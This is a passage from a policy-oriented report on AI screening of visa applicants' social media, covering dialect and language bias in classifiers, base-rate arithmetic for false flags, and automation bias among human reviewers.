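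A useful test would need groups of posts about the same event that mention the same organisation and differ only in whether the author is praising an attack, grieving, reporting or praying. Readers who know the language and the community would have to label the posts under a written legal standard. Results should be reported separately for each kind of harmless post, because a tool could flag most prayers and still have a good average. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of mourning posts, a tool would have to clear about 300 of them without a mistake.

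## Do errors fall more heavily on some dialects, languages and cultures?

A tool can have a low error rate on average and a high one for a particular group of writers. Tests have found that older toxicity detectors treated African American English (AAE) more harshly than standard English, and that recent moderation models miss far more hatred in Arabic, and in Hindi typed in Latin letters, than in English. The evidence on political stance is much thinner.

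Uneven errors do more damage in screening than in moderating single posts. Most people write in the same dialect or language every day, so the mistakes accumulate against the same people.

### How a gap arises

Language models learn mostly from text on the web, where some varieties of a language are scarce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites measurements showing that African American English (AAE) makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate share of it. Later in training, developers use reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, to teach it which answers people prefer. These models are also less accurate on texts in AAE, by about 4% on average.

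Annotators also make errors, which a model trained on their labels would learn. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

Translation can change a post's meaning before anyone classifies it. Speakers of Levantine Arabic say *to'borni*, literally "may you bury me", to people they love, and a literal English translation could alarm an officer. Translated word lists also work badly. Sabadin and colleagues tested a list of offensive words that had been translated semi-automatically from Italian. It flagged 53% of harmless English test sentences but only 4% of harmless Arabic ones, and it missed every Arabic sentence that expressed hatred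 without slurs or insults.

Even a good translation leaves out what local readers know. In Nigerian Pidgin, a politician who "chops" public money is stealing it. A model that takes the verb literally would miss the accusation and probably the author's stance.

### Measuring a gap

A fair comparison of a tool's errors across dialects uses posts with the same true label. For a tool that looks for hostile posts in two dialects, those labels could come from people who know both.

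| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 100 | 20 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 80 | 12 |
| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Precision | 80% | 13% |

The tool is four times as likely to flag a harmless post in dialect B as one in the other dialect, and about seven in eight of its flags in dialect B are wrong. An auditor who compared only the share of posts flagged, a measure called demographic parity, would still conclude that the tool treats both groups alike.

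Dubreuil and colleagues use a measure called equal opportunity, which compares sensitivity:

equal opportunity = P(flagged | hostile, dialect B) − P(flagged | hostile, dialect A).

In the example, this difference is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, where zero would mean equal treatment. The difference in false positive rates, 0.08 − 0.02 = +0.06, is more informative for an applicant who has posted nothing hostile.

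Some tests assume that posts are harmless without checking, which can distort their false positive rates. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran an older toxicity detector, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the standard English ones. To calculate false positive rates, Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless. Some presumably contained insults, and if one group contained more of them, part of the gap reflects what people wrote rather than their dialect.

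Changing one word in a sentence avoids this problem. The same detector gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and 0.90 when "Muslim" replaced "Christian". If an agency flagged everything above 0.7, it would flag only the second sentence.

Chance also produces gaps, especially when a test compares many groups. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a tool with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. The highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 posts per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages thousands of times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

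### African American English

The concern about dialect began with toxicity detectors. Sabadin and colleagues report that Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that annotators of widely used hate speech collections tended to mark African American English (AAE) as toxic. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. The labels were part of the problem, because annotators called a tweet offensive significantly less often when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

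In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same statement in AAE and in standard English and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the speaker. Most models associated AAE with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the researchers named the speaker's race, the same models chose much more favourable words. Training on human feedback widened this difference, apparently because it reduced open prejudice without removing the association with dialect.

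Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated this method with ten open models and added two Nigerian varieties. They put 260 statements into four varieties and asked the models to describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or flatmate. Their score is the difference between two log probabilities, so a score of 0.154 means an adjective became about 1.17 times as likely (e^0.154).

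| Variety | Average score for negative adjectives | Change in probability compared with standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | +0.154 | 17% more likely |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +0.123 | 13% more likely |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.167 | 15% less likely |

Few visa applicants grew up speaking AAE, so the Nigerian results better reflect the people consulates screen. A Nigerian who writes formal English would do better on this measure than an American, while one who writes Pidgin would do worse. In the neighbour scenario, the largest increase for Pidgin speakers was in the word "foreign", which became about 135% more likely.

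These effects are small. Changing a trivial detail about the speaker, such as a favourite colour, moved the scores only modestly less than changing the dialect did. For Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how unfamiliar a variety is to the models and how negative their associations are, but that figure is based on only four varieties. The study did not ask the models to make decisions about people.

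*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 17,479 tweets from AAE into standard English and then back into AAE. Six open models then labelled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. Gemma-3-27B gave the standard English version a different label from the original for 15% of tweets, and Llama-3.1-70B did so for 53%.

A rewrite can change the meaning as well as the dialect. The researchers therefore looked separately at tweets that kept their label after the round trip and whose final version native speakers considered natural. The label still changed for 13% of these with Gemma and 48% with Llama.

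Much of Llama's figure may be inconsistency. When Llama gave the original and the standard English version the same label, it labelled the third version differently in about 41% of cases. Gemma did so in fewer than 1%. A model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes will fail this test whatever the dialect. Keeping only the tweets that survived the round trip doesn't solve this, because the standard English version is another wording. Gemma's 13% is therefore the more convincing sign of a dialect effect. The researchers could have separated inconsistency from a dialect effect by also rewording the standard English tweets. The study doesn't establish which of the two labels was right, so it gives no error rates.

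### The test of dialect and stance

Dubreuil and colleagues tested political stance directly in October 2025, but their abstract overstates what they found. It lists the association of African American English with opposition to Donald Trump among the models' "significant stereotypes", while the results section reports "very little bias" linked to the dialect. Only FLAN-T5, a small model from 2022, showed an effect, recognising opposition to Trump slightly more readily in African American English and opposition to Joe Biden slightly more readily in standard English.

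The test used 339 tweets in AAE and an equal number in standard English, all about Trump, Biden or Bernie Sanders. A program from 2016 had sorted them by dialect. The researchers also compared simple and complex texts from two other collections, using the Flesch reading-ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words).

A higher score means a simpler text. The table shows the average size of the equal opportunity gaps, ignoring their direction.

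| Model | Gap by dialect | Gap by text complexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.12 |

These averages ignore direction, so chance differences can't cancel out. If the 339 tweets were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each comparison would use about 56 tweets in AAE. If a model labelled three-quarters of them correctly, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.05, which is only slightly smaller than the dialect gaps.

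Complexity mattered more than dialect in four of the five models, and some of the individual gaps were large. On debate posts about marijuana, Mistral was about 40 percentage points less likely to detect opposition in simple posts than in others. GPT-3.5 and Llama tended to classify complex posts as opposing gay rights. People who write in a second language often use short words and sentences, so complexity could affect visa applicants more than dialect does, although the study didn't look at second-language writers.

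A small test that finds little bias can't rule out moderate bias. With 56 tweets per comparison, it could easily miss a true gap of ten points. Together, the studies show that dialect changes the words models associate with a speaker, and it probably changes some sentiment labels. There seems to be no test showing that a 2026 model mistakes harmless posts for hostility or threats more often when they are in AAE, and none large enough to show that it doesn't.

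Models could also be too lenient with dialect. Haq and Saldías found that two open models almost never refused requests on sensitive topics when an instruction in AAE or Singaporean English introduced them, but refused more often when the user said they were Black. If a screening model's caution depends on explicit words in the same way, it might miss real threats in dialect.

### Arabic and its dialects

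Arabic speakers write formally in Modern Standard Arabic but mostly post in regional dialects, which also vary within countries. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, compared the prestigious dialect of Cairo with Sa'idi, the less prestigious dialect of Upper Egypt. They took Sa'idi sentences, usually replaced a single feature with its Cairene equivalent, and checked whether five small models assigned a higher probability to the original or the altered version. Four of the models favoured the altered version about 80% of the time, even though it mixed the two dialects.

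This preference had little effect on accuracy in multiple-choice exam questions. Adding one Sa'idi feature to a question changed the models' accuracy by −1.7 to +0.1 percentage points compared with the Cairene version. Adding two or more lowered it by 0.8 to 3.9 points.

On one set of questions in the same study, NileChat-4B gave wrong answers in Sa'idi to 35% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene, and wrong answers in Cairene to 32% of those it had answered correctly in Sa'idi. The two rates are similar, so most of the changes come from the model's sensitivity to small edits, and only a small part comes from a disadvantage for Sa'idi.

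*What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026) tested whether models can recognise hostility, which exam questions don't measure. It used sexist comments in Egyptian, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, and most models did worst on the Egyptian ones. This is surprising if scarce training data is the main cause of gaps, because researchers have worked more on Egyptian than on any other Arabic dialect. Ambiguity explains only a small part of the result. Models misclassified Egyptian comments more often even when annotators had agreed equally well about them. The strength of the dialect in each comment didn't explain the result either. The models may know Egyptian less well, the comments may be harder in some other way, or Egyptian annotators may judge sexism differently.

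Zaghouani (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, found a different pattern when models had to identify unsafe prompts among 24,051 that people might send to a chatbot. The prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, and the models were weakest on the Maghrebi dialects, represented by Algerian and Moroccan Arabic. An agency therefore can't assume that the dialect with the most errors in one task will have the most in another.

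The newest models still have trouble with tone. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) scored answers by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 and Kimi K3 to questions on Saudi dialect and culture. Ambiguous framing made up 37.3% of their errors, compared with 11.2% for invented facts. The models tended to get the register wrong and lose nuance. The experiment scored written answers, so it doesn't measure how often these models misjudge posts, but tone often separates a mock threat from a real one.

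### Hatred in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues have the best measurements of how often models flag harmless sentences and how often they miss hateful ones. They used sentences that native speakers had written or checked for HateCheck and its multilingual version. The harmless sentences resemble hateful ones, for example because they quote hatred, negate it or mention a minority. The hateful sentences contain no slurs, profanity or open insults. The table shows the results for two recent moderation models, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, in five of the eleven languages.

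| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hatred missed, Qwen3Guard | Hatred missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 64% | 9% | 4% |
| German | 31% | 65% | 16% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 69% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 57% | 77% | 40% |

Both models do almost as well in Spanish as in English. They miss much more in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although Arabic and Hindi are among PolyGuard's seventeen training languages.

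These models flag harmless sentences least often in Hindi because they process Hindi less well, so the low false positive rate doesn't mean they treat Hindi speakers better. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each model ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English and 0.82 in Spanish, but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. Native speakers' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of sentence, was 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

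Arabic and romanised Hindi fell further behind the other nine languages in larger models. Between a small version of Qwen3Guard and the 8B version, the average ranking score across those nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues emphasise that PolyGuard misses a lot of Arabic hatred and wrongly flags harmless sentences most often in Arabic, but their shuffling test supports only the first finding. For missed hatred, the gap between the best and worst languages was 39.3 points, and chance alone would produce 12.7. For false positives, the gap was 12.3 points, and chance would produce about 12.6 because many of the sentences come from the same templates. On this evidence, Arabic speakers face more undetected hatred, but it isn't clear that these two models wrongly flag them more often than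 speakers of other languages.

Both models were designed to check requests to chatbots, so their high error rates may not apply to general models such as GPT-5.6. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops harm detection software, but they published their code and tested none of the company's products. The sentences don't cover Persian, Urdu or posts that mix two languages. Everyday Urdu and Hindi are very similar, so the Hindi result raises concern about Urdu in Latin letters too. Error rates for posts that mix languages are largely unknown.

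### Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

In 2022 the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of how Facebook and Instagram had handled posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR considered the bias unintentional.

The errors had several causes. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Some Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor's employee also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included an armed group with "Al Aqsa" in its name. An immigration agency that built a word list from official lists of terrorist groups could make the same mistake.

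Meta then developed a Hebrew detector, but in October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was not using it on Instagram comments because the detector had too little data to work well. After the Hamas attack that month, Meta also lowered the confidence score at which its software hid comments from the Palestinian territories, from 80% to 25%. Lowering the threshold for one region creates a gap in error rates even if the software is equally accurate in every language. BSR's review describes the direction of the errors but doesn't publish error rates, so it can't show how large the gap was or how much the later changes reduced it.

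### Readers in different countries

People who share a language can disagree about what counts as hateful or sarcastic. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same English posts. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of the posts, and one pair of countries disagreed on 26%. Most disagreements came from different readings of sarcasm and from personal views on divisive topics. Language models tended to match the labels from Australia, Britain and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa.

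In the French part of the test by Sabadin and colleagues, French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. All three of the moderation models built on language models did at least about as well as these annotators. The researchers attribute this result to the contested sentences.

Groups within a country also have their own conventions. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity detector rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag performers often trade insults to show affection and practice coping with hostility. A detector that uses only the words will score these insults as if they were hostile.

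Readers from an author's own community are usually the best judges of what the author meant. If a tool and American annotators misread a Singaporean's jokes in the same way, the annotators' labels could make the tool look accurate.

### Choosing between immigrants

Language can also count against applicants when the only information a model has about their language is how well they speak English. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, gave 10,000 pairs of invented immigrant profiles to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked which immigrant in each pair had the better case for admission to the United States. The model versions dated from November 2023 and April 2024. The profiles varied in nine respects, including education, job, country of origin and English ability. Hainmueller and Hopkins had earlier given people the same task.

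Mao and Zhao estimated how much each characteristic mattered with a logit model. If V is the sum of the coefficients for a profile's characteristics, the probability of choosing the first profile is

e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂).

The first three rows below compare applicants against fluent English speakers. The last two compare a college degree against no formal education, and a job contract against a plan to look for work after arrival.

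| Characteristic | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke broken English | −0.33 | −2.34 | −1.87 |
| Tried to speak English but couldn't | −0.70 | −3.14 | −2.91 |
| Used an interpreter | −0.84 | −2.01 | −1.96 |
| College degree | +0.92 | +2.22 | +2.41 |
| Contract with a US employer | +0.61 | +2.37 | +4.39 |

GPT-3.5's coefficient for broken English is seven times the human one, but this doesn't show that it penalises broken English seven times as heavily as people do. Mao and Zhao fitted the logit model separately to each set of choices, and a coefficient grows both when a characteristic matters more to those choosing and when they choose more consistently. A single model is probably more consistent than many different people, who disagree with each other and sometimes lose concentration. That would inflate all its coefficients. Dividing one coefficient by another from the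 same column removes this inflation.

| Size of the penalty | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken English, relative to a college degree | 0.36 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Broken English, relative to a job contract | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Interpreter, relative to a college degree | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Relative to the weight they gave a degree, both models penalised broken English two to three times as heavily as people did. Relative to a job contract, GPT-3.5 also penalised it more than people did, but GPT-4 penalised it slightly less because it gave contracts so much weight. Both models treated interpreters much as people did.

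The predicted choices can be compared directly, and they matter more to an applicant than the coefficients do. If two applicants differ only in that one speaks fluent English and the other broken English, the coefficients imply that people would choose the one with broken English 42% of the time, GPT-4 13% and GPT-3.5 9%. Much of that difference may arise because the models choose more consistently than people, but the applicant is still rejected more often.

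The pattern is different for nationality. People penalised applicants from Iraq compared with those from India (−0.63), while GPT-4 slightly favoured them (+0.36). Yet when Mao and Zhao asked the models about their preferences in a separate conversation, their answers included recommendations for extra security checks on people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. An officer who asked a chatbot for advice might therefore get a stereotype that doesn't appear in its choices about applicants.

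The experiment has limited relevance to social media screening because the models read descriptions of how applicants spoke rather than anything they wrote, and had to choose one person over another, whereas a visa officer can approve both. It does show that a model can penalize someone for poor English without being instructed to.

### Narrowing the gaps

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which dialect a text is in. This kind of information helped human annotators in 2019, but in Zaghouani's tests of Arabic, putting it in the prompt didn't help models. Results improved only when the researchers built it into the model's internal representation of the text.

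Training on local examples works better. Zaghouani reports that MARBERTv2, an Arabic model trained on labelled examples, separated safe from unsafe prompts with an F1 score of 0.95 and substantially outperformed the leading general models, which had only instructions. Part of that advantage probably comes from learning how its annotators label prompts. An agency would also have to pay native speakers to label thousands of examples in each dialect, and to label new ones as slang changed.

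A third method, activation steering, changes a model while it is running. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* fed models the same sentences in AAE and in standard English and recorded the average difference in internal activity between the two versions. It then added a portion of that difference at four layers as the models processed new text. The table shows how often the sentiment label still depended on the dialect under the stricter test.

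| Model | Label changed, before steering | Label changed, after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 23% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 34% |
| Phi-3 | 26% | 22% |

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that further training and better prompts achieved less than steering. Steering changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics by at most 2.5 points, but it made Phi-3 noticeably worse at predicting standard English. It also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models such as GPT-5.6 don't have. Steering made labels more consistent, but a steered model could still give both versions of a tweet the same wrong label.

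Rewriting every post in standard English before classifying it would avoid this work, but it would add the rewriting model's errors and remove words that carry tone.

An agency could also set a separate threshold for each language, requiring a higher score to flag a post in languages where the model flags too many harmless ones. This helps if the model can distinguish hostile posts from harmless ones but scores all posts in a language too high. It would do little for PolyGuard in Arabic, where the model ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones only slightly better than chance. Raising the threshold there would reduce false flags, but the model would also miss more hateful sentences.

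## How many travellers would be wrongly flagged, and would human reviewers notice?

Almost everyone who applies to enter the United States is harmless, so even a tool that rarely makes mistakes would flag many more harmless people than dangerous ones. If one applicant in 100,000 were dangerous and the tool cleared 99% of the others, it would flag about 1,100 harmless people for each dangerous person it found. Human reviewers could clear most of those flags, but in experiments, people, including professionals trained in AI, often adopt a model's wrong suggestions.

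### From error rates to false flags

Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, all measured per person. Among N applicants, Nb are dangerous, and the tool flags Nbs of them. The other N(1 − b) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − b)(1 − c) of them. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels out N and gives Bayes' rule:

precision = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

Suppose 10 million people apply, 100 of them are planning violence, and the tool finds 90 of those. These numbers and the specificities in the table are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

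| Assumed specificity | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 99.9% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 99.99% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only ten correct flags, so the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on how rarely the tool flags harmless applicants. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless applicants.

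No test described so far comes close to showing that. Chou and colleagues measured specificities of 98 to 100% for threats, but for single posts, and most of their harmless posts were easy. Among 10 million applicants, a specificity of 98% per person would mean 200,000 false flags, and the true number could be higher because errors add up over a person's posts. When Rostami and colleagues labelled whole Bluesky accounts, their model wrongly identified 3.5% of the other users as Trump supporters. That rate would mean 350,000 false flags among the same number of applicants.

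Testing such a tool properly would also require a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one harmless person in 10,000, an agency would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless people with no false flags.

### How many people apply, and how many attack?

The real number of applications is higher than 10 million. Bhatt's *US Visa Statistics* (2025) quotes State Department tables showing 14.25 million temporary visa applications in the 2024 fiscal year. *US Immigration Visa Dashboard*, a personal project built from the department's files, gives nearly the same total and puts refusals at 3.3 million. A Federal Register notice (2025) estimates that 460,000 people apply for immigrant visas each year. For visitors who need no visa, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Revision; Arrival and Departure Record (Form I-94)*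 (2025) estimates 14,484,073 ESTA applications a year, including some from countries that may later join the visa waiver programme.

| Type of application | Number a year | False flags at 99% specificity | False flags at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary visa | 14.25 million | 142,500 | 14,250 |
| Immigrant visa | 0.46 million | 4,600 | 460 |
| ESTA | 14.48 million | 144,800 | 14,480 |
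| Total | 29.2 million | 292,000 | 29,200 |

These totals assume that everyone is screened, which the United States does not yet do. The social media question for ESTA is still optional, and ordinary tourist visas aren't on the State Department's list for online reviews. Current numbers may also be lower than those for 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) describes visa bans on several nationalities and a pause on immigrant visas for people from 75 countries.

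Attackers are much rarer than the example assumes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 237 foreign-born terrorists who planned, attempted or carried out attacks on US soil from 1975 to 2024. Of these, 44 had first entered on tourist visas, 25 on student visas, 16 through the visa waiver programme and three on other temporary visas. That is 88 people in 50 years, or fewer than two a year. The count includes people who never hurt anyone. Of the 119 terrorists listed between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2024, nine killed a total of 44 people.

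Five a year is therefore a generous estimate of how many future attackers enter with a visa or an ESTA, and it would still be generous if all 81 terrorists who entered as permanent residents, and the 15 whose visas Cato could not determine, had gone through the same screening. With five attackers among 29.2 million applications, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag about 65,000 harmless applicants for every attacker it caught. With a specificity of 99.9%, it would flag about 6,500.

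Cato's count could be too low for this purpose, because it leaves out plotters whom the authorities arrested or killed before they tried to enter. It also can't include people who would have attacked if an officer hadn't refused them a visa. But even if existing checks stopped nine attackers for every one who got in, a tool with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 6,500 people for each attacker it found.

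The count could also be too high. Some attackers became radical long after they arrived, so screening their accounts when they applied would have found nothing. Three brothers on Cato's list crossed the border illegally when they were five or younger and were arrested 23 years later. These figures also don't measure how much harm a missed attacker could do. The attacks of 11 September 2001 account for 97.8% of the deaths in Cato's data.

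### A target that is much more common

A threatening post is less rare than a planned attack. Chou and colleagues sampled 4.3 million Bluesky posts from 141,506 accounts, and moderators had labelled 33 of the posts as threats. Those 33 posts came from at most 33 accounts, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, 10 million applicants would include about 2,300 people with a labelled threat, though the moderators presumably missed some threats.

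Disfavoured opinions are probably far more common than either. When student visa interviews resumed in June 2025, the State Department wanted officers to look for "any indications of hostility toward the citizens, culture, government" and more, as quoted by the data site Voronoi. No survey seems to show how many applicants have posted something that fits this description, so the table uses an assumed rate of 5%. For every target, it uses an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%.

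| What the tool looks for | True cases among 10 million | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned violence | 100 | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| A post that moderators would label a threat | 2,300 | 2,100 | 100,000 | 2% |
| A hostile opinion | 500,000 | 450,000 | 95,000 | 83% |

The number of false flags barely changes, but precision rises from below a tenth of a percent to 83%. An agency could report that most of its flags were correct simply because it was looking for something common. But even if all 100 people planning violence were among the 545,000 flagged for their opinions, they would make up only one in 5,450 of that group.

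The 83% also depends heavily on its assumptions. If only 1% of applicants had posted a hostile opinion, precision would be 48%. A specificity of 99% is probably too high for opinions, which are hard to define and recognise. The best model in the study by Patel and colleagues wrongly flagged 8% of harmless tweets about Jews and Israel. If a tool wrongly flagged 10% of applicants without hostile opinions, it would produce 950,000 false flags, and its precision would fall to 32%.

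### Adding a human reviewer

Now suppose an officer reviews every flag, clears 95% of the false ones and upholds 90% of the true ones. Both figures are again assumptions. The example with 100 dangerous applicants would then give the following result.

| Specificity of the tool | Harmless people still flagged | Dangerous people still flagged | Share of flagged people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
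| 99% | 5,000 | 81 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 500 | 81 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 50 | 81 | 62% |

If the tool had a specificity of 99%, review on this scale would clear 95,000 harmless people. But more than 98% of the people still flagged would be harmless, and 19 of the 100 dangerous people would have got through, ten because the tool missed them and nine because reviewers cleared them.

These results are optimistic because the calculation treats every false flag as equally easy to clear. An officer would see at once that a baseball player's name isn't a slur, but a sarcastic reply without the post it answered could mislead the officer as easily as the model. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agree less with a human coder on texts that other human coders disagree about, so people and models tend to struggle with the same posts. A reviewer who correctly judges 95% of ordinary harmless posts will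 probably do worse on the harmless posts a model has flagged.

Suppose that a fifth of the 100,000 false flags come from misreadings that officers tend to share, and that officers clear only 30% of those but still clear 95% of the rest. The number of harmless people still flagged rises from 5,000 to 18,000. Asking a second officer with the same background to check wouldn't help much.

Poor reviewing would also be hard to notice. At a specificity of 99%, an officer who checked ten flags a day would see a dangerous applicant about once every five months. An officer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. If officers instead wrongly refused 5,000 applicants a year, those refusals would be hard to spot among the 3.3 million in the State Department's statistics. According to the Congressional Research Service, applicants generally can't challenge a consular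 officer's final decision in federal court, so officers would seldom learn of mistakes through lawsuits.

### Do people follow a model's advice?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook problems that the system didn't flag. In screening, an officer might uphold a false flag or miss an unflagged account that deserves attention.

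In the experiment most similar to reviewing flags, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 crowd workers decided which themes applied to excerpts from recorded community conversations. Half of the excerpts came from New York discussions about health and vaccines, and half from Boston discussions about problems in marginalised communities. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted among the answers.

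The workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. They were also more confident, but no faster. On the New York excerpts, they averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though they probably spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They still seemed to read the excerpts, since they failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't noticeably change how helpful they found them.

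The change means that the workers' answers were no longer an independent check on the model, which is the main reason for having a reviewer. It doesn't prove that the workers made more mistakes, because many of these excerpts had no single correct label.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which the correct answers were known. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group was offered error-free advice, while the researchers planted serious errors in the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

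The physicians given flawed AI advice scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, the newsletter AI-Rx reports. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points. AI-Rx presents the result as harm from exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice. The trial therefore compares bad AI advice with good, and doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

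*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted both the mistakes that AI advice caused and those it corrected. Pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, but the AI was presumably right in many of the 560, so the experts' chance of switching when the AI was wrong must have been higher than 7%.

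Time pressure left that 7% unchanged but made the resulting errors larger. With only 38 such cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in frequency. A 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military did find that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

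Fluent explanations could make the problem worse by making a model's advice seem more credible. If a model misclassified the joke about the American charity, its explanation might be that the author "calls for the downfall of the United States", which summarises the words fairly but misrepresents the person. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on human reliance on AI, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An officer can quickly check an explanation that points to one post with its thread attached, but checking a claim that someone has been "consistently hostile for five years" would mean reading five years of posts.

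Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore a system. An officer who has cleared 1,000 false flags for violence in a row may clear the next flag too quickly, even if the threat is real. The same officer may trust flags for opinions too much if most of them seem right.

### When does review help?

Human review can remove many mistakes. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, two reviewers rejected more than a third of the messages that Gemini 3 Flash had marked as violent. In the TikTok study, crowd workers wrongly flagged far fewer harmless comments than the model did, but they hadn't seen the model's answers.

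Experts seem to resist bad AI advice better when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all involved experts doing realistic work. Among the nine, the studies with similar conditions found much weaker evidence of bias, while several of the others used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that many participants had little reason to check the AI's recommendations carefully.

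Visa officers are professionals doing their own job, so we might expect better results from them than from crowd workers. But their criteria are much vaguer than those of pathologists, and unlike pathologists, they rarely learn how a case turned out. The student protest cases aren't encouraging, since the official in charge approved every referral that reached him.

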